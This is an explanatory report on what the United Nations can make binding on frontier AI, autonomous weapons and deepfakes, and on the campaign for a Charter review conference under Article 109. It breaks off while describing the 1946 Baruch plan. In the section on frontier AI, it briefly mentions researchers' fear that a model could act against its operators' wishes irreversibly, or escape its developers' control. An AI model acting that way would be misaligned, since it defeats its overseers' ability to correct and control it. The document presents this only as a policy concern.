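# Treaties on frontier AI, autonomous weapons and synthetic media in the United Nations system

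## What can the United Nations make binding?

The United Nations is an organisation of 193 states founded on a 1945 treaty, the United Nations Charter. Its members can make law by negotiating treaties in its meetings, but it has no parliament that can legislate for the world. The Charter also authorises the Security Council, one of the UN's organs, to issue orders on peace and security. For more than a decade, governments have argued in UN meetings over whether to use these powers on artificial intelligence (AI), and they now pursue separate efforts on three technologies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered.

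A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to keep. If a state breaks the rule, other states can demand that it stop and make good the damage. They have no legal claim against a state that merely ignores a recommendation. Nearly everything the UN has so far adopted on AI is soft law, the lawyers' term for resolutions, principles and declarations that guide states without binding them. Even binding treaties have no world police force to enforce them, and a government that violates one may face nothing worse than protest, lost trust and retaliation from its treaty partners.

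### Treaties, Security Council decisions and custom

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how this works. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a convention, a protocol and a pact can all have the same force. States usually consent by ratification, in which a state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding. Once the treaty is in force, that state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. When it consents, a state can attach a reservation that excludes particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that never consents to it. Much of the difficulty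 in this subject comes from that article, because the governments with the most advanced AI and the strongest armies are free to stay out.

The Security Council can bind states that never agreed to the particular rule, because all UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. These decisions need no ratification, and no member can opt out. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then decide on measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications with a country, or on military action if those would be inadequate. The Council has used this power a few times in a way that resembles legislation. Resolution 1373 of 2001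 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, and resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state groups.

A similar order on AI is legally conceivable. It would need nine votes in the Council, and any of the five permanent members could veto it by voting against it. They could also block the Charter amendment needed to remove the veto. The United States and China, where the leading frontier AI companies are based, are both permanent members. On weapons, Article 26 of the Charter gives the Council less power than Chapter VII does. It makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments, but the Council submits those plans to UN members and does not impose them. Much of the Council's work on technology is discussion, and its debates create no obligations. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the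 International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, addressed an open debate on 24 November 2026. In *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) argued that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes international custom as a general practice accepted as law. States must behave in a certain way, and they must do so because they think the law requires it. Custom can bind a state that has ratified nothing. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but treats many of its rules as customary, and Article 38 of the Convention recognizes that treaty rules can bind non-parties through custom. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can usually escape it, and the Court held in 1969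 that the practice must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The customary duty to distinguish civilians from combatants already covers autonomous weapons, because it applies whatever the weapon. For frontier AI, there is hardly any settled state practice from which a custom could develop.

### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, where the large majorities on AI appear. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives the support for the next year's resolution, in October 2026. None of those states took on a legal duty by voting yes. Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter allow the Assembly to discuss, study and recommend,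 and a larger majority does not make a recommendation binding. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, but they are not binding either.

The Assembly's binding powers concern the organisation itself. It approves the budget, divides the cost among members, and can set up the subsidiary bodies it needs. Article 13 also gives it the general task of encouraging the development of international law. It can use its powers over the organisation to open treaty negotiations by creating a committee or calling a conference, setting the subject and date, and paying for staff and rooms. The states that attend then write the text, and each government decides whether to ratify it.

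The General Assembly cannot command the parties to another treaty. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons was partly addressed to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states negotiate protocols on particular weapons. The text called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported after the committee vote that November, but the parties remained free to do less.

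Resolutions can also count as evidence of customary international law, but opposing votes weaken that evidence. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a long series of Assembly resolutions condemning their use did not establish a customary ban, because substantial numbers of states had voted against them or abstained.

### One treaty from mandate to entry into force

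The Vienna Convention is itself an example of a treaty negotiated under a mandate from the Assembly. According to the conference record in the Dutch government's edition of the treaty, the United Nations' *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969), the Assembly decided in resolution 2166 of 5 December 1966 to convene an international conference to put the law of treaties into a convention. Delegates started from draft articles with commentaries that the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the Assembly, had already prepared. In a second resolution a year later, the Assembly chose Vienna as the venue.

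The conference negotiated the Vienna Convention in two sessions, from 26 March to 24 May 1968 and from 9 April to 22 May 1969. On the last day it adopted the text by vote, with only France voting against. Adoption ends the drafting but does not bind any state. The convention opened for signature the next day. A signature subject to ratification mainly announces that a government intends to join. Its one immediate legal effect, under Article 18, is that the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

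Ratification is slower, because in many countries a parliament has to approve the treaty and change domestic law first. The encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives the threshold for entry into force as 35 ratifications. The treaty took effect on 27 January 1980, thirteen years after the mandate and more than ten after adoption. It bound no state before then, and since then it has bound only those that have joined. By February 2026 it had 118 parties, so more than a third of the world's states were still outside it.

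A treaty can therefore have many signatures and still be far from entering into force. The Convention against Cybercrime, the UN's newest crime treaty, had 96 signatures on 4 December 2026 but only 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

Negotiators decide which states, or how many, must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, and a bad choice can keep it out of force indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Several have not, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would face the same dilemma. If they required American and Chinese ratification, either country could block the treaty permanently, but if they didn't, it might take effect without binding either one.

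### Consensus against a two-thirds vote

The rule a conference uses to adopt its text matters as much as who attends. Suppose 162 states negotiate a treaty, and 160 support the final draft while two oppose it. Under the default rule for international conferences, in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, a text needs the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting. That is 108 votes, so the draft passes. Under consensus, a text is adopted only if no participating state objects, so either opponent can block it alone.

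Consensus also changes the draft well before the final decision, because negotiators who know that one delegation can block the text will soften it until that delegation can accept it. The CCW operates by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement, which pushes any deal towards a low common denominator. In November 2026 those parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules.

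If the two states that voted against a treaty do not ratify it, they have no duties under it, according to Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This matters little if they are small states with no stake in the subject. If their companies train the most capable models, however, the treaty fails to cover the main activity it was meant to regulate. Defenders of consensus rely on this point, and their argument is strong for weapons, since an army is more likely to accept a limit that its rivals also accept. But consensus does not oblige reluctant states to join either, and it lets them block what other states want to adopt in that forum.

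When one state blocks a treaty in a body that works by consensus, other states can take the text to a different forum. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the negotiating body in Geneva. Other governments took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but India has never signed the treaty.

### The three technologies and the actors behind them

Frontier AI models write text and software, analyse data and, with access to the right tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A fixed list of these models would go out of date as the technology advances, so a treaty would need a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. People could use such models to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and many researchers also fear that a model could act against its operators' wishes in ways they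 cannot reverse. A treaty would need to bind the small number of companies that develop these models, but treaties normally bind companies only indirectly, by obliging states to pass laws that apply to them. The treaty's effect would therefore depend on the few states that host these companies.

**Autonomous weapons.** An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to find and strike a target without a person approving the strike. One example is a drone that searches an area for vehicles matching a stored profile. Countries are already developing and using such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though activists cited by ABC News describe select instances in conflict zones and no widespread rollout so far. One fear is that a machine will mistake civilians for fighters and nobody will be held responsible. The Assembly's 2025 resolution,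 as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, also lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups. A treaty would mainly have to bind armies, which are part of the state, so a government that ratifies it can carry it out largely by giving orders to its own forces.

**Synthetic media.** AI tools can now imitate a particular voice or face well enough to deceive people who know it. A deepfake is synthetic media that gives a realistic but false depiction of a person or event. The harms include fraud with a cloned voice, sexual images of people who did not consent, and invented statements attributed to politicians during an election or a war. Those responsible are mostly individuals, potentially anyone with a phone, although companies supply the tools and platforms and some governments make deepfakes themselves. A treaty works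 against individuals through criminal law. Each state makes the conduct an offence, and police forces cooperate when the offender, victim and evidence are in different countries.

This difference in actors largely explains why governments handle the three in different places. Limits on what armies may do traditionally belong to the laws of war and disarmament diplomacy, so autonomous weapons went to the CCW in Geneva. Frontier AI is chiefly a civilian industry under national regulators. The General Assembly took it up and, in August 2025, created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which has power over any company. Synthetic media have no UN forum of their own. The nearest instrument is the cybercrime convention, which covers offences from ransomware and financial fraud to the sharing of intimate images without consent, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five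 nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). This division leaves gaps when an army builds a frontier model into a weapon or an intelligence service orders a deepfake, because neither case fits neatly into the forum that governments chose with companies or criminals in mind.

| Technology | UN forum | Decision behind the current work | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | General Assembly | Resolution 79/325 (August 2025): a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | No |
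| Autonomous weapons | CCW, by consensus | November 2026: parties to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News) | No new rules; existing laws of war apply |
| Synthetic media | None of its own; the cybercrime convention comes nearest | Convention adopted December 2024; 3 of 40 ratifications by 4 December 2026 (Propp) | Not yet; the convention is not in force |

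## How could a review of the UN Charter be called?

The veto and the General Assembly's lack of legislative power both come from the Charter, a treaty that its members can change in two ways. Under Article 108, states adopt a specific amendment in the General Assembly. Under Article 109, they first call a General Conference of all members to review the whole text. Governments have used Article 108 three times. They have never held a Charter review conference, although many of the 1945 signatories expected one within ten years. A coalition of civil society groups is now campaigning for one in 2030.

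### The votes each article requires

Both articles are in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, the Charter's short chapter on amendments. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the members of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN has 193 members, so each step requires 129 states. The two-thirds is of the whole membership, whereas most Assembly votes count only the states present and voting. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 65 governments can block an amendment by not attending the vote.

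Under Article 109, a conference to review the Charter can be called if 129 members of the General Assembly and any nine of the fifteen members of the Security Council vote for it. The five permanent members have no veto over this decision, so nine of the ten members elected for two-year terms could carry it in the Council even if all five were opposed. At the conference, each state has one vote, and a two-thirds majority can recommend a change to the Charter. That is 129 votes if all 193 states take part and vote. The change takes effect only after 129 states, including all five permanent members, have ratified it. Each state ratifies under its own constitution, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

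Once an amendment is in force, it binds every member, including up to 64 that have not ratified it. This is a large exception to the rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The five permanent members of the Security Council must all ratify an amendment before it enters into force, so none of them can be bound by one it has not ratified.

No permanent member can veto the decision to hold a review conference under Article 109, a point that supporters of a conference emphasize. Nor can a permanent member veto the Assembly's adoption of an amendment under Article 108, which requires no Security Council vote. Article 109 is the longer route and requires an extra majority, but its advantage is that a conference can consider the veto, the Council's membership and the powers of the other organs together, so governments can trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

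### The bargain of 1945

Article 109 came out of a dispute over the veto at the San Francisco conference, where 50 governments negotiated the Charter. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had already settled the main lines at Yalta in February 1945. *The 2024 UN "Summit of the Future"* (Lopez-Claros and Perell, 2022) describes how much resistance the veto met. Dutch diplomats warned early that year that it would make the organisation largely useless in disputes between great powers or conflicts involving their close allies. Mexico and eight other Latin American countries also objected. At San Francisco, Herbert Evatt of Australia and Prime Minister Peter Fraser of New Zealand led a group of 17 countries against the veto. The Americans and the Soviets made clear that there would be no Charter without it. In the final vote, Colombia and Cuba voted against, and 15 states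 abstained.

The opponents got a review clause in return. Lopez-Claros and Perell quote the German diplomat Georg Witschel, who thought the prospect of a conference where "the cards could be reshuffled" gave the smaller states "consolation and hope". According to the political scientist Justin Haner, John Foster Dulles, a US delegate at San Francisco, acknowledged that the Charter was accepted only because it contained a review clause. Haner (2026), in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*, calls the clause a promise that the great powers broke.

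Article 109(3) guaranteed the opponents a vote on calling a conference, but not the conference itself. If none had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one had to go on that session's agenda. The threshold for approval was easier than usual: a simple majority of the Assembly's members and any seven of the Council's then eleven members. The permanent five kept their hold over ratification.

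### The decision of 1955 and the committee that waited

At its tenth session, on 21 November 1955, the General Assembly adopted resolution 992 (X), in which it decided that a review conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council concurred in December by nine votes to one, with France abstaining. The Soviet Union voted against, but its vote did not count as a veto. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026), an article for the Toda Peace Institute, treats this as proof that a permanent member cannot block the calling of a conference. Governments have not tested the point since.

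Neither body set a date, however. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, reads the phrase "at an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of recording that states had not agreed to go ahead. Resolution 992 (X) also required the conference to meet under "auspicious international circumstances", and it set up a committee to advise on the time, place and procedures. Each time the committee reported, the Assembly voted that it was not yet time to hold the conference. The committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

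Bellion-Jourdan attributes the project's failure to the Cold War and the debate's fixation on the veto. The condition that circumstances be auspicious made matters worse because it was nearly self-defeating. Governments most want to revise the rules on peace and security when the great powers are in conflict, and nobody will consider the circumstances auspicious then.

The lower majorities in Article 109(3) applied only to the General Assembly's tenth session. A government that proposes a review conference today needs the majorities in Article 109(1), which are 129 votes in the Assembly and nine in the Security Council.

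### Three rounds of amendment

While the committee waited, governments amended the Charter through the ordinary procedure. The UN's introductory note to the Charter lists the dates when these amendments were adopted and entered into force.

| Adopted by the Assembly | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | Security Council grows from 11 to 15 members and decides by nine votes instead of seven; Economic and Social Council grows from 18 to 27 |
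| 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Calling a Charter review conference takes nine votes in the Security Council instead of seven |
| 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | Economic and Social Council grows from 27 to 54 |

The 1965 change to Article 109 was technical. In resolution 2101 (XX), the United Nations (1965) explained that the enlargement of the Security Council made it necessary to adjust this article as well.

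The 1963 vote matters more because it is the best evidence on whether a permanent member's early opposition is final. The General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Security Council. Of the five permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the change within about twenty months. Ryan infers that permanent members can change position, and the record clearly supports this.

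It is less clear why they did so. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, an early web page of the campaign for a conference, relies on a doctoral thesis by Mahmoud Sharei. Sharei found that permanent members had also withheld their support in New York for enlarging the Economic and Social Council, then ratified the enlargements later. He argues that citizens and national legislatures overruled the diplomats once the question reached the capitals. That might be true of the United States or Britain, but the Soviet Union of 1965 had no legislature that could overrule its leaders. Ryan suggests instead that decolonisation had transformed the membership and so changed the great powers' calculations. This fits better, because there were by then so many new African and Asian members that no government wanted to be the only one keeping them out of the Council.

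Ryan also sees a limit to the precedent, since enlarging the Council left the veto unchanged. All three rounds of amendments added seats or adjusted vote counts to match, and none took a power away from a permanent member. The record therefore supports some optimism about adding seats to the Council, but much less about amendments that would constrain the permanent five.

### The campaign for a conference

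The present campaign began as the UN Charter Reform Coalition at a UN civil society conference in Nairobi in May 2024. It relaunched in New York on 22 September 2025 as Article 109, and most people now call it the Article 109 Coalition. Its members are organisations and individuals. Governments can endorse its call or act as "friends" of the campaign, but they are not members. *Article 109 coalition pushes for UN Charter review in New York*, published by the member group Democracy Without Borders, reports that the network had more than 40 civil society organisations at the relaunch, including Oxfam International, and that the Minderoo Foundation granted one million dollars for the secretariat and diplomatic outreach.

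The early roadmap on the Global Governance Forum's page called for at least 100 organisations and six friendly governments by the end of 2025. The Assembly would then vote in 2027 to hold a conference, preparations would start in 2028, and the conference would open in 2030. Any amendments would still need ratification, which took between 20 and 30 months in the three past rounds, so even a conference that finished its work in 2030 would be unlikely to change the Charter before about 2032.

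The idea had some official backing before the coalition existed. An advisory board convened by Secretary-General António Guterres and co-chaired by former leaders of Liberia and Sweden recommended that the UN's Summit of the Future announce a Charter review conference on Security Council reform. The summit, held in September 2024, did not announce one.

### Which governments want one

Six governments have called for Charter review or endorsed the use of Article 109, and Brazil, India and South Africa have made the most explicit request. In November 2024 their leaders jointly called for wide-ranging reform of the Charter, including "the convening of a review conference" under Article 109. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the General Assembly in September 2025 that it was time for a "serious conversation" about Charter review. According to Haner, Kazakhstan and The Gambia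 officially endorsed the use of Article 109 at that session. Haner adds that in the weeks before July 2026, Romania called in the General Assembly for states to invoke the article, and India raised the mandate for Charter review in the Security Council.

Several other states have shown interest without committing themselves. In reply to a question from Andorra to candidates for the Security Council, Germany called the initiative "interesting" and something to think about. Ryan reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter "should also be reviewed". This wording does not commit Japan to any particular procedure.

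Haner also counts 148 states that called for UN reform at the Assembly's session in September 2025. If all of them voted for a conference, it would pass with 19 votes more than the 129 it needs. But a state can want new Council seats or a smaller UN budget without wanting to reopen the Charter. The speeches of September 2026 show that "reform" can mean different things. *UNGA speakers call for upholding UN-centered multilateralism* (Reilly, 2026) reports that Guyana's president asked for permanent representation for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, while Uruguay's wanted more representative and more austere institutions. None of the leaders Reilly quotes asked for a review conference. More than 129 states support reform in general, but fewer than ten are known to support this conference.

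Kyrgyzstan seemed likely to be the first to propose actual amendments. In June 2026 the Assembly elected it to the Security Council for the first time, for a term starting on 1 January 2027 (Mishra, 2026, *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever*). President Sadyr Zhaparov then said in an interview that in September Kyrgyzstan would submit proposals to "fundamentally amend" the Charter. According to 24.kg's *We will propose fundamental changes to UN Charter*, he wanted every state to carry out all UN decisions in full and only the UN to impose sanctions.

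Kyrgyzstan did not table the amendments in September. In the Assembly, President Zhaparov proposed two permanent Council seats for Africa, one for Latin America, and a new mechanism to make states carry out UN decisions. He also asked the permanent five to refrain voluntarily from using the veto when a state systematically ignores such decisions. *Жапаров предложил реформировать Совет Безопасности ООН* (2026), a Russian-language report of the speech by Зеркало.az, says the formal submission would wait until Kyrgyzstan was on the Council, from 1 January 2027. *Что Кыргызстан продвигал на полях Генассамблеи ООН в Нью-Йорке* (2026), the Bishkek newspaper Вечерний Бишкек's review of the delegation's week, also reports a proposed public register of how states comply with UN resolutions, but mentions no submitted amendment.

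The programme's proposal for new permanent seats would require a change to the Charter, because Article 23 names the permanent members, but its proposal for voluntary restraint on the veto would not. Zhaparov spoke of taking the proposals to a UN committee, which is different from asking 129 states to call a conference.

### The case against, and what a conference could still do

Sceptics first point out that any permanent member could negotiate for years and then decline to ratify the result. It is hard to see what any of them would gain by agreeing, since new permanent members would dilute their influence and limits on the veto would reduce their power. None of the five is among the six governments that have asked for a conference. Bellion-Jourdan notes that the United States has put financial pressure on the UN and withdrawn from international organisations, but finds more encouragement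 in China, which convened an open debate on the Charter in the Security Council in May 2026. However, one stated aim of that debate was to "safeguard the victorious outcomes of World War II", which suggests that China is content with the settlement of 1945.

Money is another difficulty. UN reform has so far concentrated on spending cuts, according to the introduction to CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026), an interview with Heba Aly, the coalition's director. Aly says the United States is also reducing its funding for the UN. A conference of 193 states, with two or three years of preparatory meetings, needs interpreters, staff and rooms, and the Assembly would have to pay for them while cutting other programmes. The Minderoo grant pays for campaigning and would not cover these costs.

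Some governments also worry that others would use a conference to weaken commitments on human rights and gender equality. Aly responds by citing the coalition's analysis of General Assembly votes, in which attempts to roll back norms on climate, gender and human rights failed to reach two-thirds. A harmful amendment would also need 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council. This reply is sound as far as the Charter's text goes, but the ratification rule makes good amendments unlikely too, so campaigners cannot consistently rely on it here and play it down elsewhere. Ryan also points out that these thresholds would not stop a conference from issuing a regressive declaration, which needs no ratification.

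Even sympathetic officials doubt that now is a good time to redesign the organisation. On the Charter's anniversary in June 2026, the president of the General Assembly said it was "difficult to imagine how we would build the house again", according to the automatic transcript of the meeting by UN Transcripts. The coalition replies that the Assembly also waited for a better moment after 1955. It expects the process to take so long that the mood at the start would be a poor predictor of the mood at the end.

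Ryan accepts the sceptics' main point that no procedure can get around the permanent five, but still wants governments to begin preparing for a review conference. One argument is that the alternative has done no better. The General Assembly has debated Security Council reform since 1993 (Euronews, 2026) without agreeing on a package. Single amendments would each face the same ratification rule. More than 140 of today's members were not among the UN's 51 founders, and a conference would give them their first formal say on its founding text.

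A review conference could also produce commitments that need no ratification. States could recommit to Article 27(3), a rarely applied rule that requires Council members to abstain from certain votes on disputes they are involved in. They could also build on the Assembly's 2022 decision to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. To limit the risks, Ryan proposes that the Assembly first pass a resolution defining the conference's scope, and that the conference open by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles.

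These gains would be real but modest, and the Assembly can make some of them in an ordinary session, as its rule on debates after a veto shows. The stronger argument for a conference is that it would put pressure on the permanent five. They would have to defend their privileges publicly in front of every government, with the whole Charter on the agenda, and refusing to ratify what two-thirds of the world had recommended would be politically harder than letting negotiations drift is now. The ratifications of 1965 suggest that such pressure can work when the great powers have little to lose, but nobody has yet tried it on the veto.

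## Would changing the Charter help to govern AI?

Campaigners for a Charter review conference often give AI as one of their reasons. *Reinventing the United Nations* (Daley, 2026) lists AI with climate change and pandemics among the risks that no single state can manage. In *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years*, Saul Kenny, the Article 109 Coalition's communications manager, wants a conference to discuss how to govern AI. Two of the coalition's funders, the Minderoo Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation, also mention AI in *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA*. In *80 years of an unfulfilled promise*, the former heads of government in Club de Madrid worry about AI's "uncontained growth".

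Daley and Kenny argue the case at some length, but neither proposes an article on AI, a body to deal with it or a power the UN would need. This is partly deliberate, since the coalition wants governments to hold a conference and decide for themselves what to change. But the omission leaves open whether AI is a reason to change the Charter or just a reason to want better international rules. Secretary-General Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI and to overhaul UN institutions in his last address to the General Assembly, in September 2026, as Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs*, but governments could regulate AI without overhauling the UN.

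### The draft Second Charter

The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) proposes a complete new Charter, reworking the 1945 text article by article, with commentary. Its drafters, mostly academics and lawyers, presented it in New York on 19 September 2024, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Revision of UN Charter discussed in New York, draft proposal presented* (2024). The draft contains no article on AI, autonomous weapons or synthetic media, and the commentary does not discuss them. This is surprising, because one of its reviewers, the Nobel laureate Jody Williams, helped to found the campaign against autonomous weapons.

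The draft adds three principal organs. A Parliamentary Assembly of 400 to 800 members, chosen by national parliaments or by voters, would sit beside the General Assembly. The Human Rights Council, which the General Assembly created in 2006, would become a principal organ. A new Earth System Council would direct environmental policy, with an executive agency and a panel of scientists under it. A council on AI could have the same structure as the Earth System Council, but the draft does not include one.

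The drafters delete Article 26, on the Security Council's plans for regulating armaments, because they think it has achieved nothing in almost 80 years. They give the task to the General Assembly, which would adopt a Protocol on Disarmament and ensure that members observe it. They have not written the protocol, but its goal is "general and complete disarmament", which would in principle cover autonomous weapons.

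The change in the draft most related to information is a small one to Article 41, which lets the Security Council cut a country's communications. The drafters replace a list that includes telegraph and radio with a general phrase, so that the article clearly covers the internet. The change does not address deepfakes.

Of the proposed provisions, a new Article 15 could matter most for frontier AI. It would let the General Assembly and the Parliamentary Assembly pass resolutions binding on every state if they found "an exigent situation that threatens human species survival in whole or in part". Such resolutions would override conflicting treaties and could apply directly to companies, which treaties rarely do. Each assembly would need a four-fifths majority, or 155 states in the General Assembly if all 193 voted. The resolutions could not single out particular countries, and the International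 Court of Justice could review their legality.

The commentary's main examples of such threats are environmental catastrophe, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and pandemics. An AI model that its developers could no longer control might also qualify, if four-fifths of both assemblies believed in the danger. Autonomous weapons probably would not qualify. The 164 states that voted for the Assembly's 2025 resolution on them would be enough for a four-fifths majority there, but few governments describe these weapons as a threat to human survival, and Article 15 excludes action on threats to the peace. Deepfakes seem even less likely to qualify.

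Two other changes would help with any treaty, including one on AI. Members could override a permanent member's veto of a Security Council resolution by a two-thirds vote in each assembly. The International Court of Justice would have jurisdiction over all members without further consent, so one state could sue another for breaking a treaty.

### A way round the permanent five

The drafters expect at least one permanent member of the Security Council to oppose these changes, so they make the new Charter easier to amend. Once it was in force, an amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each assembly and ratification by two-thirds of member states, with no special role for the permanent members. Member states would have to hold a review conference at least every fifteen years, and the Security Council would have no vote on calling it.

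That rule cannot bring the new Charter itself into force, because the 1945 rule still applies to any change in the 1945 text. The drafters therefore propose founding a new legal entity, also named the United Nations. It would come into being once 97 states, a majority of today's members, had ratified the new Charter. All existing members would automatically belong to it, and the old Charter would normally end six months later. As a precedent, the drafters cite the United States Constitution of 1787, which took effect with the consent of nine of the thirteen states although the Articles of Confederation required unanimity for amendments. Daley adds that in 1945 governments wrote a new Charter instead of amending the Covenant of the League of Nations.

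Neither precedent fits well, because the most powerful states of 1945 led the change themselves and all thirteen American states had ratified the Constitution by 1790. The new Charter would have to succeed against the wishes of some of the strongest states. The drafters concede that a country that had not ratified could claim it was not bound by the new organisation's decisions. They call this "more a problem in theory than in practice", since such countries would want to take part anyway and would be influenced by its decisions. For frontier AI it would be a very practical problem, because if the United States had not ratified, it could lawfully ignore an Article 15 resolution on its AI companies under the law of treaties.

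### What the present Charter already allows

The 1945 Charter does not mention computers, but several of its articles are broad enough to cover AI.

| Article | What it allows | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The Assembly can recommend principles on disarmament and the regulation of armaments | Resolutions on autonomous weapons | Recommendations do not bind |
| 13 | The Assembly can start studies and encourage the development of international law | International Law Commission, 1947 | States must still ratify any treaty |
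| 22 | The Assembly can create subsidiary bodies | Scientific panel on AI, 2025 | The Assembly cannot give them power over states that it lacks itself |
| 26 | The Security Council can draw up plans for regulating armaments | None adopted | The plans go to members, who need not accept them |
| 29 | The Security Council can create subsidiary bodies | Weapons inspectors for Iraq, 1991 | Any permanent member can veto a body with real powers |
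| 57 and 63 | The UN can make agreements with specialised agencies that states set up by treaty | World Health Organization, 1948 | The agency's treaty binds only the states that join |

These powers are broader than they first appear. The Security Council could use Article 29 to create a body to inspect large AI data centres, as it did for Iraq's weapons programmes. Governments could found an AI agency by treaty and link it to the UN under Articles 57 and 63. As Democracy Without Borders points out, the General Assembly could also set up a parliamentary assembly under Article 22, though only as a subsidiary body.

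Members have also changed how the Charter works without changing its words. At an October 2025 symposium, summarised in the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter*, the law professor Tenia Kyriazi gave several examples. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but by long practice an abstention by one of them does not block a resolution. The Security Council has also created international criminal tribunals, which the Charter never mentions. Kyriazi lists AI among the problems that international institutions need stronger tools to address, and expects reform to combine a few amendments with this kind of reinterpretation.

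### What only an amendment could do

Members would have to amend the Charter to create a new principal organ, because Article 7 lists the existing ones and reinterpretation could not add to them. They would also need an amendment to abolish the veto or let another body override it, and to give the General Assembly power to make law for states that had not consented.

Making an AI council a principal organ of the United Nations would do little by itself to govern AI. That status would protect the council from abolition by a General Assembly vote, but it would not give the council authority over anyone. The Economic and Social Council has been a principal organ since 1945, yet the Global Governance Forum's drafters report that many people have considered it irrelevant for decades.

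Two features of a Charter amendment would make a real difference to governing AI. An amendment binds every member, and under Article 103 obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. A company could avoid an ordinary treaty on frontier AI by moving its work to a state that had not joined, but it could not escape a Charter rule by moving to another country.

But the Charter is a bad place for detailed rules. A limit based on the computing power used in training could be out of date within a few years, and correcting it would take another 129 ratifications. Even obsolete provisions are hard to remove. The Trusteeship Council, one of the six original principal organs, supervised territories on their way to self-government and has had none to supervise since Palau became independent in 1994. The Secretary-General at the time suggested abolishing it. According to the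 Forum's commentary, members feared that this would "open up a can of worms", and the council is still in the Charter. At most, an amendment could give a body the power to make and revise rules on AI.

### How governments dealt with the atomic bomb

Governments have already faced a dangerous new technology that the Charter did not foresee. They signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, six weeks before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The United States completed its ratification between that attack and the bombing of Nagasaki, as Bellion-Jourdan notes. In a speech to the American Bar Association in Boston in August 1953, John Foster Dulles, by then US Secretary of State, called the Charter a "pre-atomic age charter" and said it was in that sense "obsolete before it actually came into force". Dulles believed that the delegates would have written much stronger provisions on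 disarmament if they had known about the bomb.

Even so, governments never amended the Charter to deal with nuclear weapons and began with the powers they had. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation.

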